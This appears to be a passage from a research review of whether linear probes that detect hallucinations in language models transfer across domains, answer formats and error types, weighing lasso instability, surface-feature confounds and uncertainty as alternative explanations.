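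Real neurons are rarely identical, but a high correlation is enough to make the choice unstable. Scale two neurons and the label to unit length, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the neurons' correlations with the label, and let $\rho$ be their correlation with each other. The lasso minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y - \beta_1x_1 - \beta_2x_2\|^2 + \lambda(|\beta_1| + |\beta_2|)$$

If only neuron 1 has a weight, that weight is $\beta_1 = c_1 - \lambda$. Neuron 2 stays at zero as long as what it could still explain is no more than the penalty, that is, as long as

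$$c_2 - \rho\,\beta_1 \le \lambda$$

When $c_1 = 0.405$, $c_2 = 0.400$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.35$, neuron 1 gets a weight of 0.055. The left-hand side for neuron 2 is $0.400 - 0.95 \times 0.055 \approx 0.348$, just under the penalty, so the lasso drops neuron 2. With 2,000 answers, the difference between the two correlations typically varies by about 0.006 from one sample to the next. A new sample could easily give neuron 2 the higher correlation, and the lasso would then keep neuron 2 and drop neuron 1.

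The two probes would share no neurons, yet their scores would correlate at 0.95 and they would detect errors almost equally well. Similarly, if ten groups of three interchangeable neurons carry a signal and each run picks one neuron at random from every group, two runs would share 3.3 neurons on average. Their Jaccard overlap would be about 0.2, although both probes read the same signal. A low overlap between two domains therefore means little until we know the overlap between two runs on the same domain.

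Attention heads show similar redundancy. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how unevenly each head spreads its attention over the preceding text, using $\log T - H(P)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the head's attention. It is 0 if the head attends equally to all tokens and $\log T$ if it attends to only one.

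An L1 probe on these values predicted correctness in three models on four datasets (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, HotpotQA and the mathematics set GSM8K), but it did not select any one head on all four datasets. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, removing the 50 heads with the largest weights from the probe's inputs slightly raised its AUROC, from 0.858 to 0.872. Removing all the middle layers lowered it only to 0.844. Since so many other heads carry the same information, the probe could select different heads on different datasets even if the signal were the same, so the different selections are weak evidence of different signals. Van Dijk did not test transfer between datasets, so the study does not show that the signal is shared either.

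### Five checks on a list of neurons

Cavus and colleagues turned these concerns into five diagnostics and applied them to H-neurons. The table gives the Gemma 3 4B results for the three diagnostics that concern a single dataset.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA (10 neurons) | BioASQ (8 neurons) | NQ-Open (4 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
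| Average Jaccard overlap between probes trained on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

One of the two remaining diagnostics compares the effect of suppressing the selected neurons with that of suppressing random neurons from the same layers. The other compares the neurons selected on different datasets and models.

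Every result in the table misses its threshold, though BioASQ's overlap of 0.69 is close. Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as rules of thumb, but few of the results would pass if the thresholds moved slightly.

For the second check, they drew five new training sets from the original one by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping). Each new set contains about 63% of the distinct original answers, so any two share many answers. Probes trained on fresh samples would probably agree less than these did.

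In the third check, only 3 of the 22 neurons selected under L1 were also among the top neurons under L2. Correlated groups would produce this small overlap, because L2 gives each member of a large group a small weight, so a member can rank below an isolated neuron that carries less information.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes detect hallucination but do not locate it in particular neurons. They think each L1 probe selects a few representatives of a larger correlated structure.

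### Overlap and transfer between three datasets

Gao and colleagues tested whether their classifier transferred but did not compare neurons selected on different datasets. Cavus and colleagues did both. In Gemma 3 4B, the TriviaQA and BioASQ probes shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open probes shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open probes shared none.

The baseline is the average overlap between pairs of probes trained on bootstrap resamples of the TriviaQA answers, which was 0.47. The overlap was 0.29 between the TriviaQA and BioASQ probes and 0.08 between the TriviaQA and NQ-Open probes. Part of this gap comes from differences in set size, since a set of 4 neurons and a set of 10 cannot have an overlap above 0.4. Even so, the overlap between datasets is lower than we would expect from instability alone, which is some evidence that the selected neurons depend on the dataset.

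Four shared neurons are still far more than random selection from all 348,160 neurons would produce, but that is a lenient comparison. Some neurons vary more than others when a model states an answer, and probes for unrelated properties might also select the more variable ones. Probes trained on shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison.

The table gives the AUROC for each training and test set, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

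| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (0.502) | 0.969 (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | 0.702 (0.676) |

All six transfers have an AUROC above 0.62. On average, they keep about 69% of the local probes' advantage over guessing, compared with 22% in Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains. The NQ-Open probe reaches 0.809 on BioASQ, so substantial transfer can occur even when the overlap is empty.

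The BioASQ probe is by far the best on its own dataset and the worst on the others. The worked example has the same pattern, in which a clean signal specific to one domain makes a probe do well there and poorly elsewhere. The TriviaQA probe scored slightly higher on NQ-Open than NQ-Open's own probe did, but the NQ-Open probe is unstable, scoring 0.702 in this run and 0.628 in another run of the same experiment.

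Cavus and colleagues interpret these results as a partly shared core alongside considerable domain-specific structure. Their candidate for the core is neuron 4146 in layer 16, which the probes selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ. It is also one of three neurons common to Gemma's TriviaQA probe and the BioASQ probe of MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same family. These two comparisons are not independent, because both match a TriviaQA probe for Gemma with a BioASQ probe for a closely related model. Cavus and colleagues also note that the neuron may be just one representative of a correlated group.

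The evidence comes from two Gemma models and three short-answer question sets, so it does not show whether law or code would share the core. The labels also count refusals as incorrect, so a probe that partly detects refusals could transfer between any datasets on which the model sometimes declines to answer, even if the datasets share no hallucination signal.

### The same checks on the evidence for separate domains

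The evidence for separate domains has not passed these checks either. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, the sets of neurons from runs with different random seeds have an average overlap of 0.467, well below 0.7. The overlap ranges from 0.351 to 0.640 across 60 combinations of model, domain and prompting style. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.467 means that two runs on the same domain share about 64% of their neurons.

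They take the overlap of 0.467 as a sign that the neurons reflect a real signal. It also sets a ceiling for comparisons between domains. If the probes for law and finance overlapped by 0.4, the difference from 0.467 would be too small to matter, whereas an overlap of 0.02 would support their claim of separate populations of neurons. They don't report this overlap. Azizian and colleagues' finding that sparse probes for different tasks mostly share under 15% of their entries needs the same kind of baseline.

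Some cells in Vaddi and Vaddi's transfer tables also rest on very few answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the moral judgement test set has 26. The probe trained on trivia scored 0.876 on it and the local probe scored 0.805, but the paper's 95% interval for the local probe runs from 0.544 to 0.935. Either probe could be the better one, so the result is not strong evidence for a general signal.

The average result is much firmer. Vaddi and Vaddi's 95% interval for AUROC is 0.742 to 0.821 within a domain and 0.545 to 0.581 across domains. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the transfers reuse the same probes and test sets, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain after a large correction. Small samples and unstable neuron lists therefore don't explain the failure of transfer, though they do weaken the further inference that different domains use separate neurons.

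Perpendicular directions in the residual stream don't prove that the signals are separate. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* attributes failed transfer partly to differences in geometry between types of hallucination. But it allows that a detector can succeed across datasets by reweighting several directions, even if the average shifts from factual to hallucinated text are perpendicular.

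### What the failure means in use

A shared signal is of little use to a hospital or law firm that wants to flag wrong answers if its detector doesn't rely on that signal. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each new domain needs its own labelled errors and its own classifier. A legal assistant that also handles financial questions would need several detectors, or a way to send each question to the right one. This advice holds whether the model has a separate signal for each domain or the probe has missed a shared one.

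*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) also reports that trained detectors lost almost all their performance outside the training domain. The performance of its own method, SpikeScore, which measures instability in the course of a model's reasoning, remained stable. The paper proposes that this instability is a coarse pattern common to all domains, whereas trained detectors go on to memorise finer correlations that hold only in their training data. If that is right, the general signal exists and ordinary training leads detectors away from it.

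Attempts to fix failed transfer by training probes on several domains have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues' probe improved with more varied training data, and Ying and colleagues' joint probe worked on every domain it was trained on, but Azizian and colleagues' probes still did poorly on a task left out of training.

The worked example suggests one reason. Mixing A and B removed the local signal only because it had opposite effects in the two domains. If A had been mixed with a domain where the signal behaves as it does in A, the probe would have kept relying on it and still failed on B. Four of Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets consist of general-knowledge questions, so mixing them may preserve signals peculiar to such questions.

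Some failures are easier to repair. On BioASQ, Cavus and colleagues' NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.540. It ranked the answers fairly well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off requires labelled answers from the new domain, though far fewer than training a new probe on 348,160 neurons. In most of Vaddi and Vaddi's transfers, the ranking itself is close to random, so a new cut-off would not help.

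## Whether the split follows subject matter, task format or type of error

Most cross-domain studies change the subject, the answer format and the method of labelling errors all at once, so a low transfer score doesn't show which change was responsible. The few that hold at least one of these factors fixed mostly provide evidence against subject matter as the cause.

### Answer format in the six-domain test

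Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains use three broad answer formats. The trivia questions call for a free-form answer, law and science offer a list of options, and finance, morality and code call for a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a program has a vulnerability. If format decided transfer, a probe trained on one task should do well on any other task with the same format. The table averages their transfer results by format.

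| Training and test domains | Transfers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both multiple choice (law, science) | 2 | 0.710 |
| Both labels (finance, morality, code) | 6 | 0.543 |
| Both labels, without code | 2 | 0.610 |
| Different formats | 22 | 0.555 |
| Different formats, without code | 16 | 0.572 |

Probes transfer unusually well between the two multiple-choice tasks, but they transfer no better between label tasks than between tasks in different formats. When code, where even the local probes are weak, is excluded, the label tasks have only a small advantage. A shared format may help only when the answers look alike. If a model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, the probe reads activations at the same few tokens in law and in science, while label answers such as "positive" and "yes" have little in common.

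Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science call for similar reasoning. With only one multiple-choice pair, this explains the result as well as the shared format does. Separating the two explanations would take several multiple-choice tests that call for different skills.

### The same format with different tasks

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, have such tests. They chose three kinds of task and found one multiple-choice and one short-answer dataset for each:

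| Task | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| Reading a passage | RACE | SQuAD |
| Common sense | SWAG | Winogrande |

They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on the residual stream of one middle layer at the answer's last token. They tested transfer only between datasets with the same format. The next table shows averages of their AUROCs.

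| Model and format | Same dataset | Between recall and reading | To or from common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.537 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.648 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answer | 0.790 | 0.701 | 0.559 |
| Mistral 7B, short answer | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.612 |

A shared format is not enough for a probe to transfer well. In Llama 2, multiple-choice probes transferred to or from the common-sense set do barely better than guessing. Probes transferred between recall and reading keep about 73% of their advantage over guessing, while those transferred to or from common sense keep about 31%. Transfer between recall and reading is stronger in both formats and both models.

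Subject matter doesn't explain this order either, because MMLU alone covers 57 subjects. The pattern is closer to Orgad and colleagues' conclusion that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills. But each combination of task and format has only one dataset, so probes could transfer poorly to SWAG and Winogrande for reasons unrelated to common sense. Ha and Vo didn't test transfer between these two datasets because the formats differ, so the results don't show whether common-sense errors share a signal of their own.

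Ha and Vo also gave the classifier inputs that mean the same thing on every dataset, which they call data-agnostic features. For multiple choice, these were the model's probabilities for the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and maximum entropy and negative log-probability across the answer's tokens. Accuracy rose in 33 of 36 transfers. AUROC for the transfer from SQuAD to TriviaQA in Llama 2 rose from 0.669 to 0.782, close to the 0.796 of a local probe without the extra inputs. The transfer from Winogrande to TriviaQA improved less, from 0.565 to 0.634.

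Part of what a transferred probe misses is therefore available from the model's output probabilities. The classifier doesn't always use this information. On the common-sense sets, it often relied more on some of the 4,096 residual stream entries than on the added inputs. Ha and Vo expected the added inputs to help most when they kept only the 300 most predictive entries, less with all 4,096, and least with 20,480 entries from five layers. The results followed that order in 24 of the 36 transfers.

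### Biomedical questions in three studies

Three of the transfer studies share only one specialist domain, BioASQ. Azizian and colleagues found little transfer between it and general-knowledge questions, while Gao and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia did transfer to it, though the two studies used different baselines. Cavus and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia did much better on BioASQ than a probe trained on BioASQ did on trivia.

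Cavus and colleagues' figures help reconcile the first two results. The table converts their AUROCs into $s$, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The conversion assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | $s$ | Share of the local probe's $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | BioASQ | 0.969 | 2.64 | 100% |
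| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 | 1.58 | 60% |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.811 | 1.25 | 100% |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 | 0.45 | 36% |

The trivia probe separates right from wrong answers better on biomedical questions than on trivia, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. It also falls 40% short of the separation a local probe achieves, which fits Azizian and colleagues' result and is compatible with the first finding.

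The asymmetry remains after the conversion, though it is smaller than in the raw AUROCs. Right and wrong answers to BioASQ questions seem to lie unusually far apart in this model, so a probe that picks up even part of the difference scores well there. The NQ-Open probe, for example, did better on BioASQ than on its own dataset. The BioASQ probe relies heavily on something that helps little on trivia.

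The split could reflect biomedical knowledge, the wording of the questions or the length of the answers. It could also reflect refusals, which Cavus and colleagues count as wrong answers, if Gemma 3 4B declines technical questions more often than trivia. Azizian and colleagues read the residual stream rather than neurons, which may add to the differences between the studies. All three studies took their biomedical questions from BioASQ, so their results cannot show whether a signal is specific to biomedicine or to that dataset.

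### One direction for each dataset

Lee and colleagues compared datasets by their directions. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of ready-made texts, one factual and one hallucinated, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The texts came from TruthfulQA and from two sets of conversational replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. For each dataset, the mean-shift direction is

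$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation over hallucinated texts and $\mu_0$ the average over factual ones.

Within a dataset, scoring texts only by their position along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, although $\delta$ accounts for under 3% of the variance in the activations. An L2 probe that used every entry reached 0.952. When Lee and colleagues removed $\delta$, the AUROC fell to 0.499, which they take as confirmation that the direction is necessary.

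The fall to chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the arithmetic guarantees it. Removing $\delta$ from every activation changes the difference between the two averages to

$$\delta - \frac{\delta^\top\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}\,\delta = 0$$

Once the two groups' averages coincide, a linear classifier can't learn to tell the groups apart, which is the principle behind LEACE. This would be true of any two groups of texts, such as sports reports and recipes, so the classifier's failure doesn't show that the signal has only one dimension.

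Two other results are better evidence that, within each dataset, hallucinated texts differ from factual ones mainly by a shift of the average. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the same difference in averages but gives less weight to noisy directions, reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. A small neural network's AUROC was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

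The shifts point in different directions across datasets. The table gives their absolute cosine similarity, averaged over the three models except in the fifth row.

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category | 0.849 |
| TruthfulQA and FaithDial | 0.138 |
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.125 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial | 0.087 |
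| Ready-made texts and the model's own answers, both on TruthfulQA (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct) | 0.095 |
| Two random directions | about 0.013 |

The highest similarity between two datasets' directions in any model was 0.154. These directions are close to perpendicular, but their similarity is well above what random directions would give, so the datasets may share a small component. Across six transfers, datasets with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.86).

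Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to types of hallucination. A model might activate different subspaces when it lacks a fact than when it exaggerates the content of a text. But $\delta$ may instead reflect artefacts of each dataset, such as its prompt template, formatting or labelling rule. The false texts also come from different sources. For example, people wrote TruthfulQA's false answers to reflect popular misconceptions, while ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies in HaluEval.

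To decide between the two explanations, the paper splits TruthfulQA by question category and compares the directions from the two halves. Their cosine similarity was about seven times the average between datasets, and the paper concludes that artefacts are not the main cause. But the two halves have the same template, authors and labelling rule, so artefacts would also produce a high cosine similarity.

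Dividing TruthfulQA's questions by category is more informative about subject matter, because the categories include health, law, finance and politics, and the division changes the topics while keeping nearly everything else the same. The error direction turned by only about 32 degrees, and it should have turned much further if each subject had its own. This is some of the best evidence against a split by subject, although it concerns falsehoods that the model reads rather than ones it generates.

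Lee and colleagues argue further that $\delta$ is not an artefact. Text length does not explain the probe's score, since length alone predicts the labels poorly (an AUROC of at most 0.610) and correcting for it changes the score by no more than 0.003. They also note that probes trained on random labels fail, that the pattern recurs in all three models, and that removing $\delta$ abolishes detection. A stylistic quirk of the false texts would produce the same three results, since the models read the same texts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only tests on freely generated answers could exclude such confounds.

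In their small pilot, the direction computed from ready-made answers failed on the model's own answers to the same benchmark, and the direction computed from the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to it. This is the clearest case of the signal changing while the subject matter stays the same. If reading a falsehood and producing one count as different types of error, the result fits a split by type of error better than a split by subject matter, though it comes from one model and one benchmark.

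Lee and colleagues expect a probe to adapt quickly to a new dataset because the signal is simple. With 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, probes on Mistral 7B averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

### The same questions in another language

Translating a question and its answer changes their wording but not their subject matter. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, and HalluScore, an Arabic set with different questions. It tested six models that handle both languages, and GPT-4o judged whether each generated answer was a hallucination.

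The detector is a small neural network trained on summary features rather than raw activations. These features measure how much the hidden states and attention patterns change from layer to layer, and how high the token probabilities are. The table gives the detector's AUROC on the Arabic TruthfulQA answers after three kinds of training.

| Model | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA | Trained on HalluScore (Arabic, other questions) | Trained on English TruthfulQA (same questions) |
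|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.647 | 0.444 | 0.507 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.789 | 0.744 | 0.433 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.701 | 0.780 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.794 | 0.741 | 0.634 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.734 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.676 | 0.626 |

On average, detector performance dropped more when the language changed than when the questions changed. The reverse was true in three of the six models, however, and SILMA's drop accounts for much of the average difference. In SILMA, a detector trained on English answers ranked Arabic answers to the same questions worse than chance. In Phi-4-mini, changing the language made no difference.

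Alansari and colleagues link good transfer between languages to how much a model's English and Arabic features overlap, which they think depends on the mix of languages in its training data. Because Arabic token probabilities are systematically lower, they rescaled each language's features separately before testing. A model may also be able to produce a fact in English but not in Arabic, in which case its errors differ between the two languages.

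They call the move from Arabic TruthfulQA to HalluScore a change of domain, and most models did better on HalluScore after training on TruthfulQA than after training on HalluScore itself. Phi-4-mini's AUROC was 0.570 after training on HalluScore and 0.718 after training on TruthfulQA. This comparison rests on very few correct answers. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 of 97.77% on HalluScore with no variation between training runs, and a detector that flagged every answer would get the same score if 197 of the 206 test answers were wrong. An AUROC with only nine correct answers is too noisy to support a conclusion, and the tests on Arabic TruthfulQA are more reliable.

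### Programming domains within one benchmark

Vaddi and Vaddi's code probes were weak even on code, but their task was to spot vulnerabilities. When a model writes code itself, its activations can be far more informative. For the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) had four models write programs and ran test suites to determine which worked. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, probes on the residual stream reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The models and probes differ from Vaddi and Vaddi's, but code as a subject evidently doesn't prevent probes from detecting errors.

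Klassert then compared a smaller shift in the data with a larger one. For the smaller shift, he used BigCodeBench, a second benchmark, whose practical tasks rely on software libraries and are sorted into seven domains, such as cryptography, networking and visualisation. For each domain, he trained a probe on the problems that did not use it and tested the probe on those that did, keeping the prompt style, programming language and labelling method the same. For the larger shift, he trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other.

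| Shift | Average change in AUROC | Share of above-chance AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|
| New domain within BigCodeBench | −0.007 | 4% |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | −0.066 | 37% |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | −0.108 | 29% |

These figures are averages over the four models, with BigCodeBench's short instructions as prompts. The probes on BigCodeBench start from AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.73, so their scores have little room to fall, but the last column corrects for that and the contrast remains. The largest loss between benchmarks was 0.127, for GPT-OSS-20B. Nemotron 3 Nano's probes did slightly better on average in domains left out of their training data.

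Two features of the design make the effect of the domain shift look small. Klassert reports the best of six ways of choosing tokens for every result, which favours high scores. The domains are also less separate than biology and law, because a problem that uses cryptography may also use libraries from domains in the training set. Even so, this is one of the few experiments that vary the subject while holding the task fixed, and the probes' performance barely changed.

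### Mathematics and logic

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offer another comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split each chain of reasoning into chunks that end in an intermediate answer and trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct. They used three mathematics sets of increasing difficulty (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. The AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B were:

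| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that probes generalise within mathematics but not reliably from logic to mathematics. Their table supports a narrower claim, since the logic probe ranks answers to mathematics problems fairly well and matches the local probe's 0.80 on AIME. Probes transfer less well from mathematics to logic, especially from GSM8K, but even a local probe reaches only 0.67 on logic, so there was less signal to detect.

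Calibration fails when probes trained on logic are applied to mathematics. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability the probe gives and the share of answers that are correct, rose from between 0.03 and 0.10 for local probes to between 0.17 and 0.31. A difference in base rates could explain this. In the training data, 44% of the intermediate answers to logic problems were correct, compared with 77% for MATH, so a probe trained on logic would tend to give MATH answers too low a probability even if it ranked them correctly. In that case, the probe would need a new cut-off rather than a new signal.

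The boundary also differs between models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the probe trained on logic scored 0.83 to 0.91 on the three mathematics sets. In QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.76 on logic but only 0.55 on GSM8K, which is also mathematics. These results should not occur if the signal divides mathematics from logic as subjects.

### Surface cues that transfer

How well a probe transfers between GSM8K and MATH depends on the experiment. Zhang and colleagues' probes lost at most 0.04 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B but much more in QwQ-32B. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three models solve the problems and then judge their own solutions, and they probed the attention heads at the point where the model gives its verdict. Their probes lost between 0.04 and 0.27 in every transfer. Both studies tested only mathematics. Gulati and Wunder also used a different numerical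 precision and reply-length limit for each dataset, and they state that their design can't separate the effects of these settings from the effect of the dataset.

They also tested whether the probes detect correctness or only the surface form of a solution. They recorded seven surface features: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, the presence of an answer marker, and the size of the final number. One detector used only these features. Another used the activations after removing everything the seven features could predict linearly. The table gives AUROCs. In every column except the local one, the detector was trained on the other dataset.

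| Model | Tested on | Local probe | Transferred probe | Surface features only | Activations without surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.567 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.774 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.723 |
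| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 | 0.448 |

A surface detector that counts characters and digits transferred more steadily than a probe that reads activations. The detector never lost more than 0.03 in transfer, and on MATH it matched or beat the transferred probe in two of the three models. A likely reason is that, in both datasets, harder problems need longer solutions and produce more errors. Good transfer therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found a general hallucination signal, since a probe that had only learned to recognise long solutions would transfer too.

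The last column could mean that most of what transferred to MATH was surface information. The removal step may also have caused some of the damage. Let $F_T$ hold the activations on the new dataset and $X_T$ the surface features there, and let $B_S$ and $B_T$ be the linear maps from surface features to activations on the old and the new dataset. Subtracting with the old map leaves

$$F_T - X_TB_S = (F_T - X_TB_T) + X_T(B_T - B_S)$$

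The first term on the right is what a correct removal would leave. The second is an error that grows with the difference between the two maps and puts surface information back in a distorted form. Gulati and Wunder think this error may have amplified the losses, but they did not test this, which would require refitting the map on the new dataset. None of the earlier six-domain or seven-dataset comparisons included a detector built on surface features, so it is unknown how much of their transfer, or failure to transfer, comes from those features.

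### Types of error

Lee and colleagues' explanation, that the split follows the type of hallucination, needs a test that sorts errors by type and keeps the subject and dataset fixed. Sparse autoencoder features might allow one. Chen and colleagues ranked such features by how much each favours the wrong answer over the right one. On a single question, the measure for feature $i$ is

$$C_i = s_i\,d_i^\top(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

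Here $s_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and each $u$ is the vector that turns the residual stream into a logit for its answer token.

$C_i$ depends on a particular pair of answers, so a feature that pushes the model from one year to another would score highly on a question about dates but might do nothing on a question about names. Comparing $C_i$ across groups of errors could therefore show whether each type has its own features. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the absolute value of $C_i$ over the whole training set and kept the top 100 of 131,072 features for a single probe. Averaging favours features that matter for many questions, so a feature that matters only for one rare type of error would probably be left out. Using the absolute value also admits features that push strongly toward right answers.

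## Whether the signal is uncertainty at all

Language models are usually less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones. On 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions in *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), the probabilities that DeepSeek-v3.2 gave to the options had an average entropy of 0.844 when its answer was right and 1.567 when it was wrong. Higher entropy means the probabilities are spread more evenly. A probe trained to detect errors may therefore have learned to detect uncertainty. This matters for the dispute about domains because uncertainty could be represented the same way in every domain and still predict errors well in one and badly in another.

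### Four things a probe might detect

The simplest form of doubt is a spread of probability over possible answers. For a question with four options, its entropy is

$$H = -(p_A\log p_A + p_B\log p_B + p_C\log p_C + p_D\log p_D)$$

Here $p_A$ to $p_D$ are the model's probabilities for options A to D. The entropy is about 1.39 when all four options are equally likely, and about 0.17 when one option has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

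With free-form answers, this kind of measure mixes doubt about the fact with variation in wording. If a model answers "Paris" six times out of ten and "It's Paris" four times, the entropy over the exact wordings is 0.67 nats, although every answer names the same city. To measure semantic uncertainty, researchers group the sampled answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which is zero here.

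Verbal uncertainty concerns only what the answer conveys to a reader. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{VU}(U\mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

where $C$ is the question, $U$ is the answer as worded, $P$ is the claim it makes, and the probability is the one a listener would give to the claim. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

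An answer is incorrect when it doesn't match the world, so a model's activations can predict incorrectness only through something that tends to go with it, such as doubt, an unfamiliar name or a stored fact that conflicts with the answer.

The three kinds of doubt often disagree with one another and with whether the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Spread also misses some errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently, as *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes. Disagreement with other models exposed some of these errors, but that information comes from outside the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating token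 probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable.

Gao and colleagues' training data do not separate error from semantic uncertainty, because ten right answers to a question nearly always mean the same thing, while ten wrong ones could all differ. The H-neurons could therefore be tracking semantic uncertainty, which alone might be enough to do well on these data, though Gao and colleagues interpret them as encoding over-compliance. Limiting the wrongly answered questions to those with ten identical answers would remove this ambiguity.

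Suppose a detector flags exactly the answers that a model doubts. If the model doubts 60% of its wrong answers about trivia and 10% of its right ones, the detector's AUROC for detecting errors is 0.75. If it doubts 25% of its wrong answers about law and 15% of its right ones, the AUROC is 0.55. The detector then seems to transfer poorly from trivia to law, although it uses the same signal in both and only the link between doubt and error differs.

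### Sorting answers by confidence and correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues tried to separate uncertainty from error in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*. They used half of 14,042 MMLU questions to find SAE features and the other half to test them. They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the middle half.

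This gives four groups of answers: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain and right, and uncertain and wrong. Two comparisons each change either confidence or correctness and hold the other fixed. The table shows how these comparisons define three kinds of feature, and the number of each kind found in each model.

| Kind of feature | More active on | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
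| Pure uncertainty | Uncertain right answers than confident right ones | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | Confident wrong answers than confident right ones | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Both of the above | 102 | 934 |

"Pure" means only that a feature passed one of the two comparisons. Patel and colleagues do not claim that a pure feature encodes nothing else, such as domain. They also did not correct for running thousands of statistical tests, so chance probably accounts for some features in every group.

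The pure incorrectness group is also unstable. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features stayed in their group, compared with 90.2% of the mixed features. Most of the pure incorrectness features that left their group became mixed.

To suppress a feature, they encoded the residual stream $h$ at the last token into feature activations $z$, set the chosen entries to zero to get $\tilde z$, and added the difference between the two reconstructions:

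$$\tilde h = h + D(\tilde z) - D(z)$$

Anything the autoencoder fails to capture stays in the stream, because the error appears in both reconstructions and cancels.

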